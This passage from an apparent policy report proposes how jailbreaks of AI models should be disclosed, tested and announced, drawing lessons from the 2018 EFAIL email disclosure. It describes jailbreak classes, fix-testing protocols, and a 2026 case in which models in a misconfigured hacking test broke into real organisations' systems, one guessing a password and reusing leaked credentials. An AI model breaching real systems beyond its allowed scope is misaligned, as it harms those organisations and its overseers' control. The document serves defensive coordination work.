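Anthropic didn't publish the increase in false alarms, so outsiders can't judge whether the fix was worth the extra blocked requests. If programmers sent a million harmless requests a day, an increase of one percentage point would block 10,000 more of them each day. Anthropic itself said the Amazon technique had only unlocked routine defensive work. If so, the fix disrupts programmers' work to prevent something that was not very dangerous.

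A block rate means little without the rate of false alarms beside it. A developer could block every jailbreak by refusing every request.

### Can anyone close a class of jailbreaks?

The main objection to borrowing the software procedure is that nobody can patch a class of jailbreaks the way a programmer patches a bug. A bug usually has a location in the code, where a programmer can correct it and show that it is gone. A model's refusals come from training, so there is no faulty line to correct, and users can phrase the same request in countless ways. Anthropic concedes much of this, saying that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible and that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch.

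Google goes further and gives this as a reason not to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote it as saying such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. For example, a developer might use a model to write many variations on a reported jailbreak and then train a classifier on all of them.

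Both positions can be true, because they concern different layers. Training a model to refuse reliably however a user asks may well take years, while training a classifier to recognise one family of tricks may take days. Similarly, email vendors could block an EFAIL leak in days, while updating the standards took years. Google's argument is a good reason not to promise a permanent cure, but a poor reason to have no channel for reports, since a developer can't block a trick it hasn't heard about.

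EFAIL also suggests that the contrast with software is weaker than the objection assumes. Vendors' patches failed against simple variations of the attack, sometimes within a day, and the makers of Thunderbird put off the proper repair because it was too much work. The important difference is that cryptographers already knew that the gadget attack could be stopped if programs enforced an integrity check. AI developers have no equivalent fix for jailbreaks that they could apply later.

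The evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether fixes generalise and last is thin and mixed. Five weeks after announcing that OpenAI had mitigated Time Bandit, CERT/CC was notifying the company of Inception and a second jailbreak. These may have exploited different weaknesses, so this shows only that one fix did not protect ChatGPT in general. Universal jailbreaks have also worked on OpenAI's later models. After the one in GPT-5.5, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention another that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. They also note that the universal jailbreaks found in two of four leading models combined simple techniques that were already public, which the two developers had evidently not blocked.

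Some results are more hopeful. The attacks from the prompt-injection competition worked far less often on Gemini 3 Pro than on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the defence Anthropic tested in January 2026 withstood a long effort to find a universal jailbreak.

A coordinator needs to know how well a fix for one reported jailbreak works against closely related jailbreaks six months later. None of this evidence measures exactly that, and neither does Anthropic's 99% figure, because it covers only the technique in the Amazon report. Developers could fairly easily publish figures on this.

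A well-resourced developer seems able to block most of a known class of jailbreaks for a while, but not to close it permanently. Sharing jailbreak data would help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to do this, as carmakers might share data on self-driving car crashes, and their proposed clearinghouse would host data for training classifiers. A developer could then train its classifier on variants found in a competitor's model before anyone tried them on its own model.

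### Checking the fix

Müller's test of the unfinished Thunderbird patch is a good model for checking a jailbreak fix. He knew the attack better than the people writing the patch, and he tested it before users depended on it. A finder or coordinator should likewise ask to test the developer's fix before the embargo ends. The developer should give permission in writing, since the tests may otherwise violate its usage policy.

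| Test | What the tester does | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | Repeats the reported jailbreak many times on the same product, version and settings | The reported technique now fails in a stated share of attempts |
| Held-out variants | Tries versions of the jailbreak that the developer did not see while making the fix | The fix covers more of the class than the reported examples |
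| Harmless requests | Compares refusals before and after the fix on ordinary requests about similar subjects | Ordinary users pay a known and acceptable price |
| Other routes | Repeats the tests on older versions, the paid interface and cloud platforms | The fix covers each route that the developer names |
| Later versions | Repeats all the tests whenever the developer changes the model or classifier | The fix still worked on the date of the latest test |

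Testers need to retry the originally reported jailbreak more times than people might expect, because one that works only sometimes can easily fail ten times in a row. If the true success rate is 1%, the chance of no successes in 300 independent attempts is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A tester who sees none in 300 can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. After ten failures, the tester can have the same confidence only that the rate is below about 26%, since 0.74^10 is also about 5%.

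Held-out variants matter most, because a developer that trains a classifier on 20 examples can expect it to block those 20, just as Enigmail's first patch presumably stopped the attack its developers knew about. The coordinator could give the developer two-thirds of the known variants at the start and keep the rest for the test. This leaves the developer with less to work with, so it should receive the remaining variants as soon as the test is over. If the jailbreak is already in use, the coordinator should share all the known variants immediately and ask the finder to devise new ones for the test.

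The harmless requests should include some that come close to the forbidden subject. For a cyber jailbreak, these are requests for help with debugging and repairing known flaws, and for a biological one, ordinary questions from nurses and biology students. A classifier that never blocks requests for recipes or holiday plans may still block so many of these that the product is useless to the people asking.

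Someone other than the developer should do at least part of the testing. CAISI's tests of Fable 5's old and new safeguards make Anthropic's account more credible, although the public has seen only Anthropic's summary of the results. Testers should record whether the model complied, and delete the harmful answers once they no longer need them.

Suppose a jailbreak worked in 80% of attempts before a fix. Afterwards, the original version works in none of 300 attempts and the held-out variants work in 24 of 300, or 8%. Refusals of harmless requests rise from 2% to 3%. The developer can truthfully announce that it has blocked the reported technique and greatly weakened the class, with slightly more false alarms, but not that it has blocked the whole class. If the variants had worked 60% of the time, the coordinator should treat the report as still open, even if the original version no longer worked.

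Calling a jailbreak "fixed" is therefore risky. "Mitigated", the word CERT/CC used for Time Bandit, is better but still needs details. A useful statement includes the product, version and date, the test results for the original report and its variants, and any routes the fix doesn't cover. The developer should also say when it will test again, because a later model may have lost the protection.

An embargo on a hosted model can reasonably end once such a defence is in place and has passed these tests, even if some variants still work. For downloaded weights, a developer can claim only that a corrected version is available.

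## Warning the public and publishing the details

EFAIL's researchers planned to publish their paper at 9 am German time on 15 May 2018. They warned the public a day earlier, without details, so that people with a lot to lose could stop decrypting email in time. An explanation of the attack was public within two hours of the warning, and the full paper within four.

### The last morning of the embargo

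Sebastian Schinzel posted the warning on Twitter at 8 am on 14 May in Germany (11 pm on 13 May in California). He wrote that the flaws might expose encrypted emails, including old ones, and that no reliable fixes existed. He advised anyone who used PGP or S/MIME for "very sensitive communication" to disable it in their email program for now, according to *Uninstall or Disable PGP Tools, Security Researchers Warn*, a news report reposted by McNeil (2018).

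The EFF emailed its own warning to its contacts at the same hour, as a staff member mentioned later that day (Okuda, 2018, *On PGP*). Its advice was broader than Schinzel's. It told all PGP users to "immediately disable and/or uninstall" any tool that decrypted email automatically, and to use another secure channel such as the messaging app Signal (copied to GnuPG's public mailing list in Mirimir, 2018, *Attention PGP Users*).

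| German time, 14 May | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:00 | Schinzel and the EFF warn the public without explaining the flaws |
| 09:17 | Mirimir copies the EFF's warning to GnuPG's mailing list |
| 09:45 | Werner Koch explains on the same list how the attack works |
| 11:03 | Koch posts his account of the researchers' messages to GnuPG |
| 11:52 | Schinzel releases the full details |

Koch's explanation was only a few paragraphs long, but it revealed the main idea of both attacks. It also advised users to avoid HTML email. He had written most of it over the weekend for a reporter who had asked him about the paper. Within an hour, someone on a mailing list for network operators linked to it and summarised the attack in one sentence. Early that afternoon, chano79thstreet (2018), in *Email security*, told the same list that the embargo was broken and gave the address of the researchers' website.

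People still disagree about who broke the embargo. In his 35C3 talk, Schinzel blamed "the GnuPG people". Matthew Green wrote on Cryptography Engineering that someone "dumped the bug onto a mailing list", which fits Koch's post. According to the report McNeil reposted, the Munich newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung appeared to break the embargo, and Tech Monitor wrote that the newspaper leaked the full report. TechTarget wrote that the warnings led people to find a link to the paper within hours.

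These accounts may all be partly true. Koch's post is the earliest explanation with a known time, while the reports about the newspaper don't give an hour. Koch had reason to keep quiet. That morning he quoted a notice from the copy he had received in April, which warned in capital letters against sharing it on public mailing lists. But the researchers had already warned the public that encrypted email was unsafe, and by his account nobody had given him a publication date. They could hardly expect GnuPG's main developer to say nothing while people asked him whether to uninstall it.

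The researchers had also briefed journalists. According to *a unified timeline*, compiled by the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, Robert Hansen said a journalist would not give him the paper because the embargo let reporters, but not other researchers, see it. Reporters were therefore questioning developers about a paper that some of those developers had not been able to read.

The EFF posted its notice before the leak, although Green and Bruce Schneier both wrote that it came afterward. Mirimir had copied the notice to the list 28 minutes before Koch's explanation appeared. Green and Schneier may have been thinking of a second, longer EFF post, which came out once the paper was public. The order matters because the notice helped set off the leak.

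### Was the warning a good idea?

Green defended the EFF's advice. People complained that the EFF had not listed which programs were safe, so users of safe programs might worry for no reason. Green replied that they should worry, because an attacker could get their messages from anyone they had written to. He considered the advice mild and temporary, and was not persuaded that people whose lives depended on secrecy would respond by sending their secrets unencrypted.

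The EFF had another reason for telling people to stop sending encrypted email as well as reading it. In its longer post, it explained that each new message gives the recipient a reason to open a vulnerable program. It also predicted that variants of the attack might follow within days, and they did.

Schneier, who was on the EFF's board, largely defended its advice but called the researchers' teaser, which announced the vulnerability before they published the details, "a really bad idea".

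Hansen wrote that the EFF had "behaved irresponsibly", though he sympathised with its need to give the same advice to activists in many countries with different setups. He was replying to someone who feared that people would die because they had stopped encrypting, but who knew of no confirmed case. Lesley Carhart, a security specialist quoted in The Parallax's *What ‘EFail’ means for your email privacy*, objected that Signal could not replace encrypted email for every purpose and that it was irresponsible to remove a working protection without a practical substitute. The makers of several encryption products, in a joint statement published by Proton, called the message from the EFF and the press misleading and potentially dangerous.

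Privacy International's *#efail and PGP* instead told users to keep using PGP, turn off remote content and display emails as plain text. It argued that switching off PGP would force people to send unencrypted emails, a far greater risk than a complicated attack on a few targets.

Some users probably went back to ordinary email, although nobody seems to have counted them. But Privacy International badly underestimated the attack when it told readers that an attacker had to be extremely skilled and the victim had to have an unusual setup. Direct exfiltration worked on Apple Mail's default settings, and Schinzel said that anyone who understood a little HTML could carry it out. Turning off remote content did not reliably stop it.

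The EFF's warning had several faults that were easier to avoid than the panic:

- It did not tell readers which programs were affected. A later EFF FAQ sent them to tables in the academic paper.
- It concentrated on the wrong standard. TechTarget counted 51 mentions of PGP in the EFF's post and one of S/MIME, which was much more vulnerable.
- It told people they could uninstall their tools. The FAQ then cautioned that removing PGP software could cut users off from their keys and their old messages.
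- It had no end. The EFF wrote later that the question it heard most often was how long "for now" would last.

People who had no alternative to PGP were in the worst position. In its FAQ, the EFF told them it could not recommend any email program until the patches arrived, and suggested decrypting messages on the command line. Micah Lee, a former EFF employee, mostly agreed with the advice but wrote in The Intercept that for human rights workers and many others, giving up PGP for a while meant giving up email.

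The advance notice also achieved little. The researchers had meant to give users 25 hours, but Koch's explanation cut this to less than two. The warning came out at 2 am New York time and the full paper was public before 6 am, so most Americans who relied on encrypted email slept through the whole notice period.

By December, Schinzel had decided he probably wouldn't warn people ahead of publication again. He explained in his talk that when researchers announce a flaw and then refuse to discuss it, journalists ask whoever is available, and those people guess. Some guessed that turning off images was enough, while others decided that PGP was finished forever. Both mistakes kept circulating long after the paper came out. Hackaday's *PGP Vulnerability Pre-Announced by Security Researcher* (2018) summed up what outsiders knew between the warning and the paper as "somebody on Twitter said encrypted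 email is broken."

A warning before publication can still be justified. Eleven days later, before GPGTools had released a fix, Lee told Apple Mail users that the recommended workaround had failed. He had three reasons, none of which had applied on the morning of 14 May: the details of EFAIL had been public for almost two weeks, others had probably found the same bypass, and well-known experts were telling people they were safe.

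### An announcement by Pliny the Liberator

In July 2026, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a technique that Pliny said worked on every major AI model. Pliny withheld the details for a disclosure period. As with EFAIL, the public heard about a serious weakness before it could learn the details.

Withholding the method was sensible, but a claim to have broken every major model is hard to assess without a list of versions, the kinds of request that got through, and the number of attempts. It remains the announcer's claim until the developers or independent testers confirm it. The public can also do even less in response than it could after Schinzel's warning, because an ordinary chatbot user has no setting to turn off.

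An announcement like this mainly affects other people who look for jailbreaks. They learn from it that a search across models is likely to succeed, and some of them work fast. That same month, *Policy Pulse* reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks within hours, and compared them to those that had forced Fable 5 offline. The comparison also suggests that a finder might hesitate to publish everything because a government might respond by restricting the model.

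A finder might announce early to put pressure on slow developers or to get credit for being first. A coordinator can apply the pressure privately, and the finder can protect their claim to credit by publishing a cryptographic hash of the report. The hash is a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about the contents as long as the report includes some random text. When the report comes out, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the finder had the report when the hash was published.

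### Four companies, one fault, seven weeks

In a case from the summer of 2026, several AI companies had the same problem but published about it on different dates. Nobody had jailbroken their models. A testing company had asked the models to attack computers in an exercise, which turned out to be connected to the internet.

The company was Irregular, an Israeli startup that tests models' hacking abilities for leading AI developers. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that a "misunderstanding" between Anthropic and Irregular had left machines running Claude connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all broke into real organisations' systems.

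The most fully described incident involved Google's Gemini. According to Huxiu's *谷歌承认Gemini在安全测试中自主入侵三家企业，四巨头模型越狱事故均出自同一评测公司* (2026), the target was a fictional company that shared its name with real ones. Gemini guessed a password to enter one system and used login details it had found in public code to enter two others. It stopped each time once it recognised that the company was real. Huxiu calls the incidents jailbreaks in its headline, using the word in its common sense of a model getting out of its test environment. A coordinator would need entirely different people to fix these incidents than to fix the jailbreaks this report covers.

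Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told the developers in late July and later confirmed that all four cases were part of the same issue. The companies then went public separately.

| Company | When the public heard |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July |
| Meta | 5 August |
| OpenAI | By 7 August |
| Google | 18 September |

OpenAI's date is uncertain because accounts differ on which of its incidents belong to the case. Huxiu includes the widely reported breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. Сизов (2026), in *Тести безпеки штучного інтелекту самовільно хакнули кілька авторитетних інтернет-ресурсів*, treats that breach as separate from Irregular's tests. A joint statement would have settled which incidents belong.

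The staggered announcements also made one fault look like several. *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) presented Anthropic's news as a sequel to OpenAI's. Meta's announcement came next and added to worries about whether developers could contain their models, according to *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (Claims Journal, 2026). Constantin pointed out that four companies losing control of four models would be evidence of a problem with the models, whereas one badly configured test is evidence of a problem with a supplier.

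In early August, Irregular called the first three incidents "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but refused to say whether other clients were affected. Later that month, Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) described the industry reconsidering how it tests models and cited incidents at "at least three firms", although Google had by then known about a fourth for weeks.

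If all four companies had published on 5 August, Anthropic would have waited six days longer and Google would have published 44 days sooner. The public would have learned the number of companies involved and the common cause at the same time, and Irregular's other clients would have known what to check. A common date would not have prevented the break-ins, which happened in May. The companies should still have immediately told the organisations their models had broken into, whatever the publication date.

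Google said that it had notified the three companies and federal regulators, that Gemini had caused no damage, and that the model had behaved appropriately by stopping. These points might justify a short delay while Google investigated, but they don't explain why it confirmed the incidents only when journalists asked, more than six weeks after Anthropic and Meta had described theirs.

### How much detail to publish

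When an embargo ends, a coordinator can release each kind of detail separately, because each kind helps and endangers different people.

| Detail | Who benefits | Who is endangered | When to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the jailbreak exists, and its effect | Deployers, regulators and customers | Few people directly, though other jailbreakers learn that a search can succeed | On the agreed date, or sooner if attackers are using it |
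| Affected products and versions | Deployers, who can check what they use | Possible victims, if a listed product has no defence yet | On the agreed date, with the status of each product |
| Class of weakness | Researchers and developers nobody notified | Possible victims, if a skilled attacker can rebuild the jailbreak from the description | In general terms, after the affected developers have tested a defence |
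| Test results | Customers comparing products, and anyone checking the severity rating | Possible victims, if the results direct attackers to the weakest product | After the fix, with the number of attempts |
| Exact inputs | Developers and independent testers | Anyone an attacker could harm with a model that is still vulnerable | Privately to trusted testers, and publicly only if the inputs no longer work anywhere that matters |

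Harmful answers, such as instructions for a weapon, do not belong in the table because nobody outside a small group of testers needs them.

EFAIL shows that a general description of a weakness can reveal almost as much as a working example. Koch's post described only the class of weakness, without a working example, but the direct attack was so simple that the description gave a competent programmer most of what they needed to build it. A coordinator can check for this before publication by giving the draft and a good AI model to a skilled tester who has never seen the jailbreak, and asking the tester to rebuild it. If the tester succeeds in an afternoon, the draft is too detailed.

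Publishing EFAIL's full details did have a benefit. Because Hanno Böck understood the attack, he could show within a day that Enigmail's first patch did not work. If the researchers had kept the method secret, users might have trusted the patch. Permanent secrecy about a jailbreak carries the same risk, since the public would have only the developer's word that a fix worked. Giving the exact inputs to a few independent testers and letting them publish success rates would preserve most of this benefit without giving the inputs to attackers.

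A working attack on ordinary software becomes less dangerous after publication as people install the patch, but a published jailbreak may stay dangerous for longer. Its inputs can work for years on old copies of a downloaded model, and they may also work on a new model whose developer never received the report. CERT/CC's usual practice of describing the flaw but leaving out the working attack therefore suits jailbreaks even better than ordinary software flaws.

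### Who can act on a warning

The best argument for warning people who used encrypted email about EFAIL at all is that they could protect themselves by turning off automatic decryption, asking their correspondents to do the same, and moving sensitive conversations to Signal.

Unlike the email users affected by EFAIL, people harmed by a jailbreak usually can't protect themselves by switching something off, because the harm comes from somebody else's use of the product. Telling the general public to stop using AI models would inconvenience hundreds of millions of people and protect almost none of them.

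The warning should also address others who can act on it. Deployers can add their own stopgap defences. If the jailbreak helps with cyberattacks, companies can patch the software that the jailbroken model is best at attacking and watch their networks more closely. Regulators and customers can ask the developer why a safeguard failed and whether it has been fixed.

Prompt injection is an exception because its victim is often the AI agent's own user. A warning could help by telling people to disconnect the agent from their email or bank account until a fix arrives. Whoever writes the notice should therefore identify the victim before deciding what to tell users.

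A public warning before the agreed date makes sense only if somebody can use it to reduce the harm and the coordinator can't reach them privately. This will seldom be true for a jailbreak of a hosted model. It is more likely for downloaded weights, since nobody has a list of the deployers. But deployers also need to know what to do, so even then the warning and the instructions should be published together.

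### What a joint notice should contain

All the affected developers and the coordinator should publish the same notice at the same time, or at least link to it. It should include:

- **The effect**, in words a reader outside the field can understand, and whether anyone is known to have used the jailbreak.
- **Every product tested**, with its version and one of a few fixed descriptions, such as "not affected", "defence tested", "no defence yet" or "no reply".
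- **Test results** before and after the fix, including refusals of harmless requests.
- **Separate instructions** for deployers, people running downloaded models and ordinary users. If users have nothing to do, the notice should tell them so.
- **Disagreements**, with each vendor's objection in its own words beside the coordinator's test result.
- **What the coordinator is withholding**, why, and how a qualified tester can ask for it.
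- **The time of the next update** and the conditions under which the advice will end.

Suppose the coordinator in the earlier example is ready to publish on 15 April, after notifying six developers. The core of the notice could be short:

> A technique can make AI models from six developers give detailed help with breaking into computer networks. Five developers have added defences to their hosted services, and outside testers have checked those defences. Company F's defence does not yet cover customers who use its model through cloud platforms. Those customers should turn on the filter described below. Anyone running a downloaded copy of Company B's model should add a classifier, because the developer cannot protect that copy. People who use these services through a website or app do not need to do anything. The coordinator is withholding the method and will publish the next update on 22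 April.

Saying in the public notice that Company F's cloud customers are still exposed gives attackers one useful fact. The coordinator has to decide whether those customers' need to know outweighs that risk. If Company F can contact all of them privately, the notice can leave out the detail until the defence is ready. If it can't, omitting the detail would leave the customers defenceless against anyone who found the gap independently.

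A single notice also makes confusion like that after EFAIL less likely. On 14 May, a user could read that PGP was unsafe, that it was perfectly safe, or that the developers had never heard of the problem. *Kommentar* (2018), from the German technology publisher Heise, called the disclosure a textbook case of the process going as wrong as possible. It blamed both researchers and the media for seeking attention. jericho complained that companies were scrambling to respond to headlines before anyone could read the paper.

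### If the secret gets out early

The full paper was released about two hours after Koch's explanation. A coordinator should expect to have no more time than that, so the notice should be written in the first week of the embargo and updated whenever a vendor's status changes. Each vendor should name someone who can switch on an emergency defence, and a deputy in another time zone. The vendors should also agree beforehand that the coordinator can end the embargo without asking everyone's permission.

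The response should depend on what has leaked.

| What is public | What the coordinator should do |
|---|---|
| A rumour that a jailbreak exists | Alert every vendor and keep to the date, unless the rumour is leading people to take harmful precautions |
| A fairly accurate description of the weakness | Ask vendors to switch on whatever defences they have, then publish the notice without the method |
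| Working inputs | Do the same, warn known deployers directly, and ask the site to remove the inputs; a developer with no defence should restrict or withdraw the affected service |
| Evidence that attackers are using it | Do the same, and tell the authorities and any likely victims immediately |

The EFAIL researchers published everything after the leak. This was reasonable because Koch had already explained the main idea, and users needed reliable information more than attackers needed the remaining details. If a description of a jailbreak leaks, the coordinator should usually publish the notice early but still withhold any inputs that the leak didn't include.

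The coordinator should also keep a dated acknowledgement from every vendor. Koch's mistaken claim that the researchers had never contacted GnuPG spread across the security community before Schinzel could rebut it. Schinzel received hate mail, and someone called him a murderer. Koch later found the old messages, but Schinzel said "it was too late" by then.
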